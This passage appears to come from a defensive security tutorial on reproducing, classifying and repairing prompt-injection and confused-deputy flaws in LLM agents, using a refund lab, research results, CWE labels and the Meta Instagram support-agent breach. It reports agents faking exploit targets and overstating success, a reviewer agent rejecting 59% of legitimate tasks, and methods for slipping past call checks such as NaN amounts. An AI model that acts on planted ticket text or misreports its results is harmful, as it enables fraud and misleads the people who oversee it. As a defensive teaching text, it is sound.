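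Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range's machines had automated protection, but there were no human or AI defenders to respond to an attack.

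The models also had an advantage that AISI hadn't intended. A misconfigured router let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is still impressive, but it shows what the models could do from a partly compromised position rather than from outside. A wrong starting state can distort a blue team's exercise in the same way, so the package has to describe the starting state and someone has to check that description.

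Without an answer key, failure is hard to interpret. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted Zero Energy, AISI couldn't have told whether the network was secure or the model was too weak. Grading a defender would be harder still, because nobody has a full list of the routes a repair should close. The red team also has to break in and write the package before the blue team can start, which is useful practice for the red team but delays the blue team's work. A planted flaw is better for people learning to repair their first confused deputy.

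### Whether students learn from it

None of these grading schemes measures learning. A check mark in WebGoat shows that a student completed an attack once, and AIxCC and AgentDojo score software. *SEED* (2007) reports an evaluation by the labs' own developers, who had used ten labs in three courses over four years. That history and the number of institutions that have since adopted SEED are good evidence that teachers find such labs practical, but they don't show whether students would have learned more from a lecture, or from logs instead of a full exploit.

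The case for each degree of disclosure therefore rests on what the tasks require, not on measured results. A teacher could test it by randomly giving half the class the full package and the other half only the logs. Some weeks later, the teacher would give everyone a different agent with the same weakness and compare how many in each group diagnosed and repaired it. One class would probably be too small, because with 30 students in each group and true success rates of 50% and 70%, a conventional significance test would miss the difference more than half the time.

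## Reproducing the exploit before repairing it

Once the blue team has the package, it first has to make the agent issue the false refund again. It also needs evidence that this refund has the reported cause, which is the harder step and one people often skip.

### What counts as a reproduction

Rerunning the red team's script is not enough, because it may print "refund issued" when it reaches its last line, whether or not the payment service recorded anything. *PoC-Gym* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. The exploits often looked valid when they ran, but tracing the program's execution showed that fewer were correct than it seemed. Common errors included writing the expected result into the code and attacking a simulation of the flaw.

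Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, measured a similar gap on 80 flaws in web applications, pairing three agents with three models. Depending on the pair, the exploit code ran without errors in 25% to 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 8.8% to 21.3%. They define the trigger rates as shares of the exploits that ran, but each rate matches a whole number of flaws out of 80, so they are probably shares of all 80 flaws. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

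Many of the failures came from the conditions surrounding the flaw. In up to three attempts, the best pair reproduced 60% of the cross-site request forgery flaws but none of the SQL injection flaws, partly because it struggled to set up the databases they needed. Published exploits often leave out such conditions. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) gives the example of two reports on the same well-known flaw that don't specify the test platform, the step that triggers the failure or how to verify the result.

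An agent that can't set up the real target may build a fake one. In *ReproBench*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models only the catalogue numbers of 30 known flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices, and asked them to reproduce each flaw three times. In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote a program that imitated the flaw and attacked that. Only 8 of the 150 flaw-model pairs led to a reproduction on the device's real software. For one flaw, the agent in one of the 15 runs checked whether the manufacturer's software was available and found that anyone could download it. In the other 14 runs, the agent assumed the software wasn't available and built an imitation.

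The refund lab uses a mock payment service, but the vulnerability is in the software that executes the model's refund calls, and the lab runs that software unchanged. The mock only replaces the service where the harm would occur. If the blue team instead wrote a short program that issued a refund whenever it saw a certain phrase, they would learn nothing about the shop's agent.

Finding a variant is different from reproducing the reported failure. Suppose a member of the blue team files an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund. This is a real flaw, but it comes from the agent granting refunds too readily, not from planted text. Fixing either flaw could leave the other in place.

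Automated tests can also fail to distinguish the two. *CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. An input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, reviewed a full run by the model GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed, they judged that 89 had triggered some other flaw and 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Not counting those 99 as passes lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

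In one case involving HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, the reported flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but the model's input crashed the code that reads another. The input passed because the repaired version also fixed that unrelated flaw. A misleading report makes such mistakes more likely. In tasks where both the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the original crash report, 28 of the 70 accepted inputs (40%) triggered the wrong flaw.

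These verdicts are uncertain too, since a language model made many of them and nobody has checked them independently. But the problem can also affect training. *Mastermind* (2026) describes a system that learns from CyberGym's results and gets a larger reward for reproducing the target flaw than for causing "a wrong crash". The system uses the same comparison of two versions to tell these outcomes apart, so it would sometimes get the full reward for reproducing the wrong flaw.

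Confirming an impact is also separate from reproducing the exploit. A tester with the mock key could issue a £50 refund on each of the lab's 20 orders and show that £1,000 was at risk. That would help a manager decide how urgent the repair is, but it wouldn't show that a customer could cause any of the refunds, because the tester never used a ticket.

### The argument for reproducing first

The argument has three premises:

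1. A repair aimed at an unconfirmed cause may miss the real one.
2. Nobody can test a repair without a case that failed before it.
3. The failing case can become a regression test, which developers rerun after later changes to check that the flaw hasn't returned.

If these are true, the blue team should reproduce the failure before it makes a permanent repair.

The refund lab illustrates the first premise. The £20 refund on order 7 could have come from a stolen staff password, a staff member's mistake, an agent that grants refunds too readily, or text planted in the ticket. If the cause was planted text, changing the password wouldn't fix it, and the shop might not find out until the next false refund.

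*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applies this premise in an automated repair system that patches a flaw only after reproducing it. Because of this rule, the system left 2 of 101 flaws unrepaired when it couldn't produce a working exploit.

P2Patch also records each run of an exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. "Inconclusive" covers timeouts, failed builds and other breakdowns of the test itself. Without that third category, a broken test would look like a successful repair. The refund lab needs it too, because an outage at the model provider would prevent false refunds just as a good repair would.

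An experiment by Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, illustrates the second premise. In their system, one agent retrieves documents, another reviews the proposed action, and a third carries it out. They planted a fake approval in a document and counted how many unsafe actions went through. With their authorization checks on, the answer was none. But it was also none with the checks off, because the reviewing agent never approved an unsafe action. This attack therefore tells us nothing about whether the checks work. (The reviewer was so suspicious of the fake approval that it also rejected 59% of the legitimate tasks when the checks were off.)

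Removing the repair afterwards and rerunning the exploit makes the test stronger. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that requires an exploit to work on the original program, fail after the patch and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 of its patches passed, but the evidence is thin because the results are self-reported and only one of the three programs was an independent project. The check is particularly useful for agents because the provider may update the model on the day of the repair, and that alone could stop the false refunds. In that case, the refunds would not return when the blue team removed the repair.

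The third premise is true, but a regression test only shows that one attack no longer works. P2Patch attacks each of its patches after the patch blocks the original exploit, and in 41 of the 101 trials it found another way to exploit the same flaw. Some of these may be slight variations of the same attack, since no automated check confirmed that they were distinct.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also describe a real repair that failed in this way. Plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use, let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. In 2016, its developers added a check that each file's path began with the path of the permitted folder. This stopped the reported attack, but an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name. The developers fixed that more than nine years later.

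There is also some evidence that having an exploit does little to improve the repair itself. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored the finished patches against attacks the repair system had never seen. Patches made without an exploit blocked 78.1% of these attacks on average. Giving the system one exploit raised this to 80.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Attacking the patches and repairing them again raised it to 84.7%, a gain much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.002). Flaws the system failed to reproduce counted as zero, which partly explains the small first gain. In one case, though, the exploit made the repair worse, because the system repaired only the route it had been shown, while the version without an exploit made a broader repair.

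*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern with 62 flaws in Go programs. When the repairing agent could read the exploit's source code, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' own tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, so the agents had mostly got better at stopping the exploit they were shown.

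A patch that stops an exploit can still break the program or leave the cause unrepaired. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports that a manual review of 51 such patches from its own repair tool found 17 that broke intended behavior. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, and warns that it may only suppress the symptom, for example by removing a critical function. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that two patches can pass all the same tests even though only one repairs the cause.

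All of this evidence concerns software that writes patches, and a student may learn more from an exploit than a program does. Still, it suggests that reproducing an exploit is mainly useful for testing the repair, and that the blue team should attack the repaired agent with new tickets as well as the original one.

### Objections

If customers are taking real money through the agent, the shop should switch off the refund tool within minutes, whatever the cause turns out to be. This contains the attack but doesn't repair the flaw. Staff now have to issue refunds by hand, and somebody will eventually want the tool back. Before turning it back on, the shop needs to know what went wrong. It can save the ticket, the logs, the agent's memory and the model version while it contains the attack, then reproduce the failure on a copy.

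Containment and reproduction compete when the same few people have to do both, or when switching something off destroys the evidence. In those cases containment should normally come first, even if the shop never finds out exactly what happened.

Reproducing an exploit can do harm on a live system, and the test agents that broke into real companies show that a lab can fail to contain it. Testers usually limit the risk by choosing evidence that harms nobody. Instead of stealing a secret, a tester can plant a canary, a harmless marker such as a fake account number, and check whether it appears in the wrong place. In Mellafe Zuvic's measurements, each canary was newly generated, so a model couldn't have known it beforehand, and the addresses the canary might be sent to led nowhere.

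Some systems have no safe copy. If an agent controls a hospital's only medication pump system, nobody should reproduce a false dose on it. The hospital can still test parts of the failure, such as by checking on a spare computer whether the software would accept the call. It would have to repair the system on weaker evidence and say so in the record.

Some flaws are plain from the code. A developer who reads the refund agent's software can see that nothing checks who asked for a refund, and she shouldn't have to run a model 20 times before adding that check. But reading code is less reliable than it feels, and she may not know whether the payment service has a check of its own.

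In a case from Ding and Wu's review of CyberGym, a patch looked incomplete, so two separate passes by a language model agreed that the supposedly repaired program still contained a flaw. Human reviewers then found that the program already included a later repair, and nobody could trigger the remaining flaw. Missing access checks are also hard to find by reading code because, as He and colleagues point out, they have no name to search for, as a dangerous function does. A quick test would often settle whether a suspected flaw is real.

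### Two questions about one refund

For the customer to get a false refund, the model has to write the refund call, and the software around it has to execute the call. In a run where the model writes at most one such call,

P(refund) = P(model writes the call) × P(software executes the call, once written).

A test of the whole agent measures only the combined effect of the model and the software around it. If 20 runs produce no refund, the model may have ignored the planted text, or the software may have blocked the call. This matters to the shop because protection that depends on the model may vanish when the shop switches to a cheaper one, while a check in the software would remain.

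Mellafe Zuvic tested LangChain separately from the model by removing the model and supplying a fixed tool call, which LangChain carried out. When he sent the same call through ScopeGate, an authorization check he designed, the mock back end recorded nothing. A companion test showed that LlamaIndex's default code also carried out such a call.

Because the call is fixed, nothing about the model can explain why one call went through and the other didn't. For the same reason, the test can't show whether any real model would write such a call. His separate sweep of 27 models examined that question, and the cheaper models attempted the action about three times as often as the flagships.

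That comparison is only a rough guide, because both groups included models with rates well above the rest. He also put models in the cheaper group because their prices suit high volumes of traffic, not because he knew which models companies use.

The wording effect he found with GLM-4.7 also appeared in other models. Fitting the planted text to the task, instead of using crude wording, raised the attempt rate from 0% to 57.1% for Gemma 3 12B and from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large. A blue team that tried only the crude wording on Gemma would have concluded that the attack didn't work. But with Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the fitted wording lowered the rate in Spanish from 24% to 4%. He doesn't claim to know why, because the tested copy was compressed and wrote its tool calls as plain text. All of these trials used scenarios he wrote himself, one way of delivering the text, and a single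 exchange with the model.

Safin and colleagues use a separate measure for each question. The *judgment bypass rate* is the share of attacks on unsafe tasks in which the reviewing agent's judgment failed or never took place. The *unsafe action rate* is the share of unsafe tasks that the system carried out. In their second attack, they replaced the reviewer with a routine that forged approvals, so the bypass rate was 100% by construction. The unsafe action rate was 100% with the authorization checks off and 0% with them on.

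They then tested the two checks one at a time: a signature on each approval and a separate list of permitted actions. Against an attacker who held the signing key, the list alone stopped every attack and the signature alone stopped none. They ran this comparison only once, on 60 tasks, but testing both checks together would not have shown that the signature was useless against this attacker.

### Four controls for the refund lab

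Suppose the blue team runs the red team's ticket 20 times, rebuilding the agent each time, and the mock payment service records a false refund in 14 runs. That confirms the failure but not its cause. Four controls, each changing one thing, can largely establish the cause.

The blue team runs a clean version of the ticket 20 more times, with harmless text about the parcel in place of the planted passage. If the agent still issues refunds, at least some of the original 14 may have had nothing to do with the passage. If the agent issues none, a passage that made no difference would have only about a 1 in 600,000 chance of being present in all 14 runs that ended in refunds.

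The blue team restores the planted text and removes the mock key from the refund tool's code. The team leaves the tool in place, because removing it would change the list of tools in the prompt and perhaps the model's behaviour. The model should still write the call in a similar share of runs, because the key was never in its prompt, but the payment service should refuse it. A refusal would show that the refund depends on the agent's authority. If a refund appears anyway, the service isn't checking keys, and anyone who can reach it can get a refund.

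The blue team copies the refund call from the log of a successful run and gives it to the agent's software without running the model. The session should be the same as before, with a logged-in staff member who asked only for a summary. If the software issues the refund, it doesn't check what the staff member asked for. The team has to reset order 7 before replaying the call, or the service may reject it because the order already has a refund.

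The blue team uses the customer's own account to ask the payment service directly for the £20 refund. The service should refuse. If it doesn't, the customer never needed the agent, and repairing the agent wouldn't fix the real problem.

The results might look like this:

| Test | Model writes the refund call | Refund on record | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | 14 of 20 runs | 14 of 20 runs | The failure is real |
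| Clean ticket | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs | The planted text selects the refund |
| Key withheld | 13 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs | The refund uses the agent's authority |
| Replayed call | No model involved | 3 of 3 tries | The software executes the call unchecked |
| Customer calls directly | No agent involved | 0 of 3 tries | The customer lacks the authority |

Together, the controls cover the three parts of the test for a confused deputy: the attacker can't do the act directly, the deputy can, and the attacker's input selects it. A crash would take less work to confirm, because it is obviously a failure whoever caused it. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that a tester can confirm an authentication flaw only by comparing what happens with and without a valid login.

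In a lab, the direct call is the weakest of the four. The mock service refuses the customer because somebody built it to accept only the mock key. To learn whether the shop's real payment service would refuse, the blue team has to inspect that service's settings or, with the owner's permission, try the call there.

### How many runs are enough

A defender who runs the ticket once will probably see a refund if the true rate is 70%, but has a 30% chance of seeing nothing and concluding that the red team was wrong. Even 14 refunds in 20 runs leave a good deal of doubt about the rate. A common way to express that doubt is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p̂ in n runs, its ends are

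(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 20, this is (0.796 ± 0.223)/1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The blue team can say that the exploit works often, but not that it works 70% of the time.

The same caution applies to perfect scores. In one of Mellafe Zuvic's tests, which used a payment assistant based on a WhatsApp service, two models attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. The Wilson interval for that result extends down to about 72%.

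After a repair, the blue team hopes to see no refunds at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs in a row | 95% upper bound on the refund rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore good evidence that the repair did something, since an unchanged rate of 70% would almost never produce them, but they are poor evidence that the agent is now safe. When no failures occur, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Ding and Wu use this approximation for part of their review, where they rechecked 40 tasks they had labelled free of inconsistencies and found no errors, which still allows an error rate of up to about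 7.5%.

The refund lab's scope permits 200 runs. The planted ticket, the clean ticket and the test without the key use 60 of them. The remaining 140 are too few to bring the upper bound on the rate below 2%. To claim a rate below 1%, the blue team needs the exercise lead's written approval for more runs.

A partial improvement is even harder to establish. Suppose the blue team adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and refunds fall from 14 in 20 runs to 8 in 20. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time.

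These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the team chose the number of runs in advance. A team that keeps running the test until it gets 20 clean runs in a row will get them eventually, even from a fairly unreliable agent. The bound also applies only to the ticket, model and settings the team tested. After 299 clean runs of one ticket, a differently worded ticket could still succeed every time.

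If the repair is a check in the software, replaying the call is a better test than running the model hundreds of times. The same call in the same session should get the same answer every time, so a few replays are enough, and the team can spend its effort on calls with other amounts, orders and sessions. The team should still run the whole agent, in case the model finds a route that avoids the check. If even one false refund appears, the team should find out how that call got through.

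## Classifying the failure and choosing the repair

Once the four controls have established how the false refund happened, the blue team has to classify the weakness that caused it, because the classification affects the repair. People tend to clean the input if they think the problem is injection, and to check the user if they think it is authorization. In the refund lab, the most obvious version of either repair would still let the customer get a false refund.

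### How public schemes label it

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered list of types of flaws. At least three of its entries could apply to the refund lab.

*CWE-441* is MITRE's entry for the confused deputy, which it also calls an "unintended proxy or intermediary". It covers a product that receives a request and forwards it without sufficiently preserving its origin, so that the product appears to be the source. In MITRE's example, untrusted code on a computer chip can't read certain secret registers, so it uses the memory controller to copy them to a location the code can read. The controller makes the copy under its own identity, which has access. In the repaired chip, the controller passes on the identity of the requesting code, and the chip blocks the copy.

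Many products forward requests for good reasons. GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a copy of the full CWE-441 record, therefore gives three conditions for calling this a vulnerability:

1. The product has different access from the component that sent the request.
2. The attacker can't send the request to the target directly.
3. The attacker can create a request that the product doesn't explicitly intend to forward on the requester's behalf.

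MITRE classifies CWE-441 as a fairly abstract entry. Its parent, CWE-610, covers cases where an outsider controls a reference to a resource they cannot reach directly. In its mapping notes, MITRE allows people to assign CWE-441 to a real vulnerability only after checking whether a more specific entry beneath it fits better.

The confused-deputy label may also be too broad to determine the repair on its own. MITRE concedes that one could call the confused deputy a fundamental part of most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. In SQL injection, for example, the program already has the right to use the database, and the attacker makes it do so in an unexpected way. Developers fix this with parameterised queries, not by forwarding the user's identity.

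MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing user input from developer directives. It is more specific than its parent, CWE-77 (command injection), and MITRE prefers that level of specificity for recording root causes.

However, according to the mapping notes, a different entry may be needed if the prompt draws on third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The ticket in the refund lab is such a source. MITRE doesn't name the entry to use instead.

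The third candidate is CWE-862, missing authorization, in which software lets someone perform an action without checking whether they are allowed to. This describes the replayed call well, since the lab's software issued the refund without any check. The entry is not about language models, which suits this case because the software would be just as faulty if an ordinary bug had written the call.

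Other schemes start from the attack. Mellafe Zuvic places indirect prompt injection under LLM01 in OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, and under AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. OWASP's newer list for agents includes ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", ASI02, which covers tool misuse, and ASI03, which covers identity and privilege abuse. One false refund could reasonably go under all three, because the customer redirected the agent, and the agent misused a legitimate tool and used a privilege on behalf of someone who lacked it.

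Most of these labels are compatible because they describe different parts of the same event. In one of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427, prompt injection let an attacker make a service fetch data from any web address. MITRE classifies that kind of fetch as CWE-918, a subtype of CWE-441, so in this incident prompt injection led to a type of confused deputy.

### Is a language model "inherently confusable"?

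The parent class of CWE-1427 suggests that prompt injection is a variety of command injection. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that this comparison is dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model, unlike a database, doesn't handle data and instructions differently.
2. Therefore, developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.
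3. If a system acts on the model's output, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.
4. Therefore, developers should limit the system's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

David C also bases his urgency on the history of SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because many websites had been built around databases without protection. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way.

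One objection is that the first premise describes current models, while "inherently" applies to all models. The experiment with separate streams gives this objection some support, but a shop has to protect the agent it has now. If David C is wrong about future models, a shop that followed his advice will have some unnecessary safeguards, which is a fairly small loss.

A more important objection is that a confusable model doesn't have to make a confusable agent. The deputy in the refund lab is the model together with the software that holds the key. If that software blocks refunds during a summary, the customer gets no refund, however confused the model is. David C contrasts language models with classical confused deputies, which developers can fix, but developers can also fix an agent's actions in the classical way, and his own advice depends on this. "Inherently confusable" therefore describes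 the model better than the whole agent.

The third premise is the right assumption for a designer to make, because the shop may change models and the customer can keep trying. It would be too pessimistic as a forecast for any one ticket, since some models in Mellafe Zuvic's tests never attempted the unauthorised action.

David C and MITRE disagree most clearly about sanitizing user input. MITRE rates it as highly effective against CWE-1427, and rates clearly separating input from the developer's instructions as moderately effective. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

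MITRE's rating makes sense for programs like the one in its example, which accepts two CWE numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker adds a request for a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the repair is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because valid input has a narrow, fixed form. David C is right about the refund lab because a complaint about a late parcel has no fixed form, and a filter that rejected anything resembling an instruction would also reject "please refund me".

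MITRE's other example, a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its prompt, is less convincing. MITRE first adds an instruction not to reveal the token and says this significantly reduces the risk. It only later suggests keeping the token out of the prompt, which is the better repair because the model can't reveal a token it never received.

### Two versions of the refund lab

A small change to the refund lab makes the disagreement over labels easier to see. In the *ticket version* used so far, a staff member asks for a summary, and the ticket contains the customer's request. In the *direct version*, the customer logs in and asks the agent for a £20 refund. The agent issues it, although customers are not allowed to order refunds.

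| Definition or scheme | Direct version | Ticket version |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy's diagnosis | Confused deputy | Confused deputy |
| Siu and colleagues | Confused deputy | Indirect prompt injection |
| CWE-441 | Fits | Fits if the customer counts as the source of the request |
| CWE-1427 | Doesn't fit a plain request | May fit, but MITRE advises caution |
| CWE-862 | Fits | Fits, though an ordinary check on the user would pass |
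| ATLAS | No injection needed | AML.T0051 |

Only the direct version meets Siu and colleagues' condition, because the logged-in user in the ticket version is allowed to order refunds. Hardy's diagnosis fits both versions.

Now suppose the blue team reads "confused deputy" and adds a check on the logged-in user's rights. Let U be the set of actions that the user may order, and let T be the set of actions that the user's task needs. The new check allows an action a if

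a ∈ U.

The software refuses the refund in the direct version, where the refund is not in U, but issues it in the ticket version, where it is. The blue team would not discover this by testing only the direct version, however long they tested.

MITRE's remedy for CWE-441 has the same gap. According to GCVE's record, an intermediary should preserve the identity of whoever initiated a transaction and forward it all the way to the target. In the ticket version, the staff member initiated the task. If the agent forwards her identity, the payment service receives the identity of someone who may order refunds, so it pays the customer. Forwarding the customer's identity would work, but the agent's software can't reliably detect that the customer's words led to the call.

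The repair for both versions is to require

a ∈ U ∩ T,

so that the software allows an action only if the user may order it and the task needs it. A summary needs the agent to read one ticket and write a reply. A refund isn't in T, whoever asks for it.

The hard part is deciding what belongs in T. If the model decides after reading the ticket, the planted text can lead it to treat a refund as necessary for the summary. Software therefore has to set T before the model sees the ticket. The simplest way is to give staff separate buttons. "Summarise" grants permission to read one ticket. "Refund" prompts the staff member to enter an order and an amount, then grants permission for that one payment. The agent loses some flexibility, but most staff already know whether they want a summary or a refund.

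A request such as "sort out this ticket" is harder because a refund may well belong in T. Here the software can hold the refund until the staff member approves it. It should show her the order, amount and recipient from the tool call rather than the model's description of them, which the planted text may have influenced.

*DelegateGuard* describes a more general way to tie authority to a task. A trusted adapter turns the user's request into a grant that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may carry, and the permitted operations and destinations. A monitor outside the model checks each proposed action against the grant. The agent can pass a narrower grant to another agent but can't widen it. If the user cancels the task, the software revokes every grant derived from that task.

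The developers tested five office workflows with planted instructions in tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. Two open models proposed what the attacker wanted, one in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a second experiment with longer conversations, the leakage rate fell only to 20%, from 84.4%, over 90 runs. The agents completed all their tasks.

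The guarantee depends on the adapter issuing the right grant. DelegateGuard's prototype uses templates for each kind of task, and DelegateGuard doesn't infer what the user wants from free text. If someone at the shop writes a "Summarise" template that includes refunds, the monitor will allow refunds even when the user asked only for a summary.

### Filters, reduced privilege and checks on each call

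A filter reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is easy to add and stops some crude attempts. David C accepts techniques that make an attack harder, such as marking outside text as data, but advises suspicion of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. In the direct version, a filter might find nothing to block, since a customer's polite request for a refund isn't an attack.

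Reduced privilege takes authority away from the agent. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A random correspondent can't use a company's privileged tools, so an agent reading an email from one shouldn't be able to either.

In the refund lab, this rule stops both versions. Once the agent reads a customer's ticket, it has only a customer's rights, and customers can't issue refunds. If the ticket also contains an email from a courier, then on a cautious reading of the rule, the agent keeps only the rights that the customer and the courier share, which may be almost none.

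The drawback is that the agent can no longer issue a legitimate refund after reading the complaint that justifies it. The shop could use one agent to read tickets and another to issue refunds. But if the first agent sends its summary to the second, the summary may include planted text. The staff member should therefore enter the order and amount herself, or the software should pass on only values it can check, such as an order number from the shop's own records.

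Checks on each call look at what the model proposes just before the software acts. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate for this purpose. It puts each tool call through five stages:

1. *Scope.* The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. *Authorization.* Restricted values, such as the account that receives a payment, must be on an approved list.
3. *Money ceiling.* The amount must be an ordinary finite number within the permitted range.
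4. *Idempotency.* If the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key, which limits repeated payments.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate refuses anything that hasn't passed every stage, and any error also counts as a refusal.

The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Planted text can change the account number in a proposed call, but it can't add that account to the approved list.

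Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared ways around the check, including look-alike letters, invisible characters, values of the wrong type, altered tool names and strange amounts. The current version of the check allowed none of them. An earlier version had allowed one, in which the amount was NaN ("not a number").

The bug is easy to make. Suppose a program refuses a refund if the amount is greater than £50. Any such comparison with NaN is false, so the program allows the refund. The repaired check allows a refund only if the amount is finite and between zero and £50, so it rejects NaN. A check should generally specify what it permits, because the programmer may not think of everything it should forbid.

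Next he gave an attacking model, GLM-5.2, 40 attempts and told it why whenever ScopeGate refused a call. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. This was a better test than the fixed list because the attacker could learn from its failures, but it used only one model and few attempts.

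A check that refuses everything would also have passed those tests. Mellafe Zuvic therefore ran ten legitimate calls, five with each of two models, and ScopeGate allowed them all. With only ten calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 26%, even if the calls were a random sample of a shop's work. He wrote the control and most of the tests himself, and he calls for broader testing by others, including attacks that poison the policy.

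A more serious limitation for the refund lab is that ScopeGate would allow the false refund, given a valid idempotency key and a policy that permits ordinary refunds. In Mellafe Zuvic's main demonstration, ScopeGate could refuse the payout because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list. The lab's false refund goes to a real order, for £20, under a £50 ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic says a check on each call should consider the user and the session, but his published algorithm uses the session only to look for the idempotency key and never checks what task the user requested.

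The shop could fix this without changing the algorithm by loading a different policy for each task. The policy for summaries would list only the tool that reads tickets, so ScopeGate would reject the refund at its first stage.

| Repair | Direct version | Ticket version | Staff member orders a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Probably allows | Blocks some wordings | Usually allows |
| Check on the logged-in user's rights | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
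| Privileges drop to those of the text's author | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks if the agent has read the ticket |
| ScopeGate with one policy for all tasks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| User's rights and task both checked | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

The option in the last row is the best choice for this shop. ScopeGate's limits on amounts and recipients are still worth adding, because planted text could otherwise turn a staff member's legitimate £20 refund order into one for £2,000.

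### Meta's support agent

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta provided for people who had lost access. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains that users could ask the tool to send a password reset link to their email address. The system didn't properly verify that the address belonged to the account, so a stranger could give their own address, receive the link and choose a new password. They could then log in if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

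The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The true number of stolen accounts may be lower. Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners.

The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit* calls the flaw prompt injection in its title and a confused deputy in its text. Confused deputy is the better label because the attacker couldn't send the reset link directly but could get the support system to send it where the attacker chose. The attacker didn't need to make the model ignore its instructions, because the model was supposed to send reset links.

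Siu and colleagues' condition doesn't strictly cover this case, because people locked out of their accounts haven't confirmed their identity. It fits well if we put the stranger in the user's place.

In its letter, Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Meta has an interest in separating its AI product from the breach, but the explanation is plausible and consistent with the repair it planned, which was to check the address against the account before starting a reset. The claim that the tool worked is weaker. From the account owner's point of view, the model and the code behind it were one deputy, which gave a stranger the means to enter the account.

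This case is almost the reverse of the ticket version. Limiting the agent to its task would not have prevented the exploit, because the task was to reset a password. The exploit worked because nothing checked whether the requester had the right to that reset.

Such a check also depends on knowing who is asking. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* relays a claim by The CyberSec Guru that when an automated identity check appeared, attackers got past it with AI-generated selfie videos made from the victims' public photos. If that is true, some attackers also exploited a second flaw, which comparing email addresses wouldn't repair.

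Meta disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users authenticate again. It also began to review similar recovery systems across its platforms, which addresses the underlying weakness rather than only the one vulnerability fixed by repairing the email check.

### The Copilot Studio vulnerability

Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-21520, a flaw in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and described it as exposing sensitive information to an attacker who hadn't logged in. The description doesn't mention prompt injection or agents.

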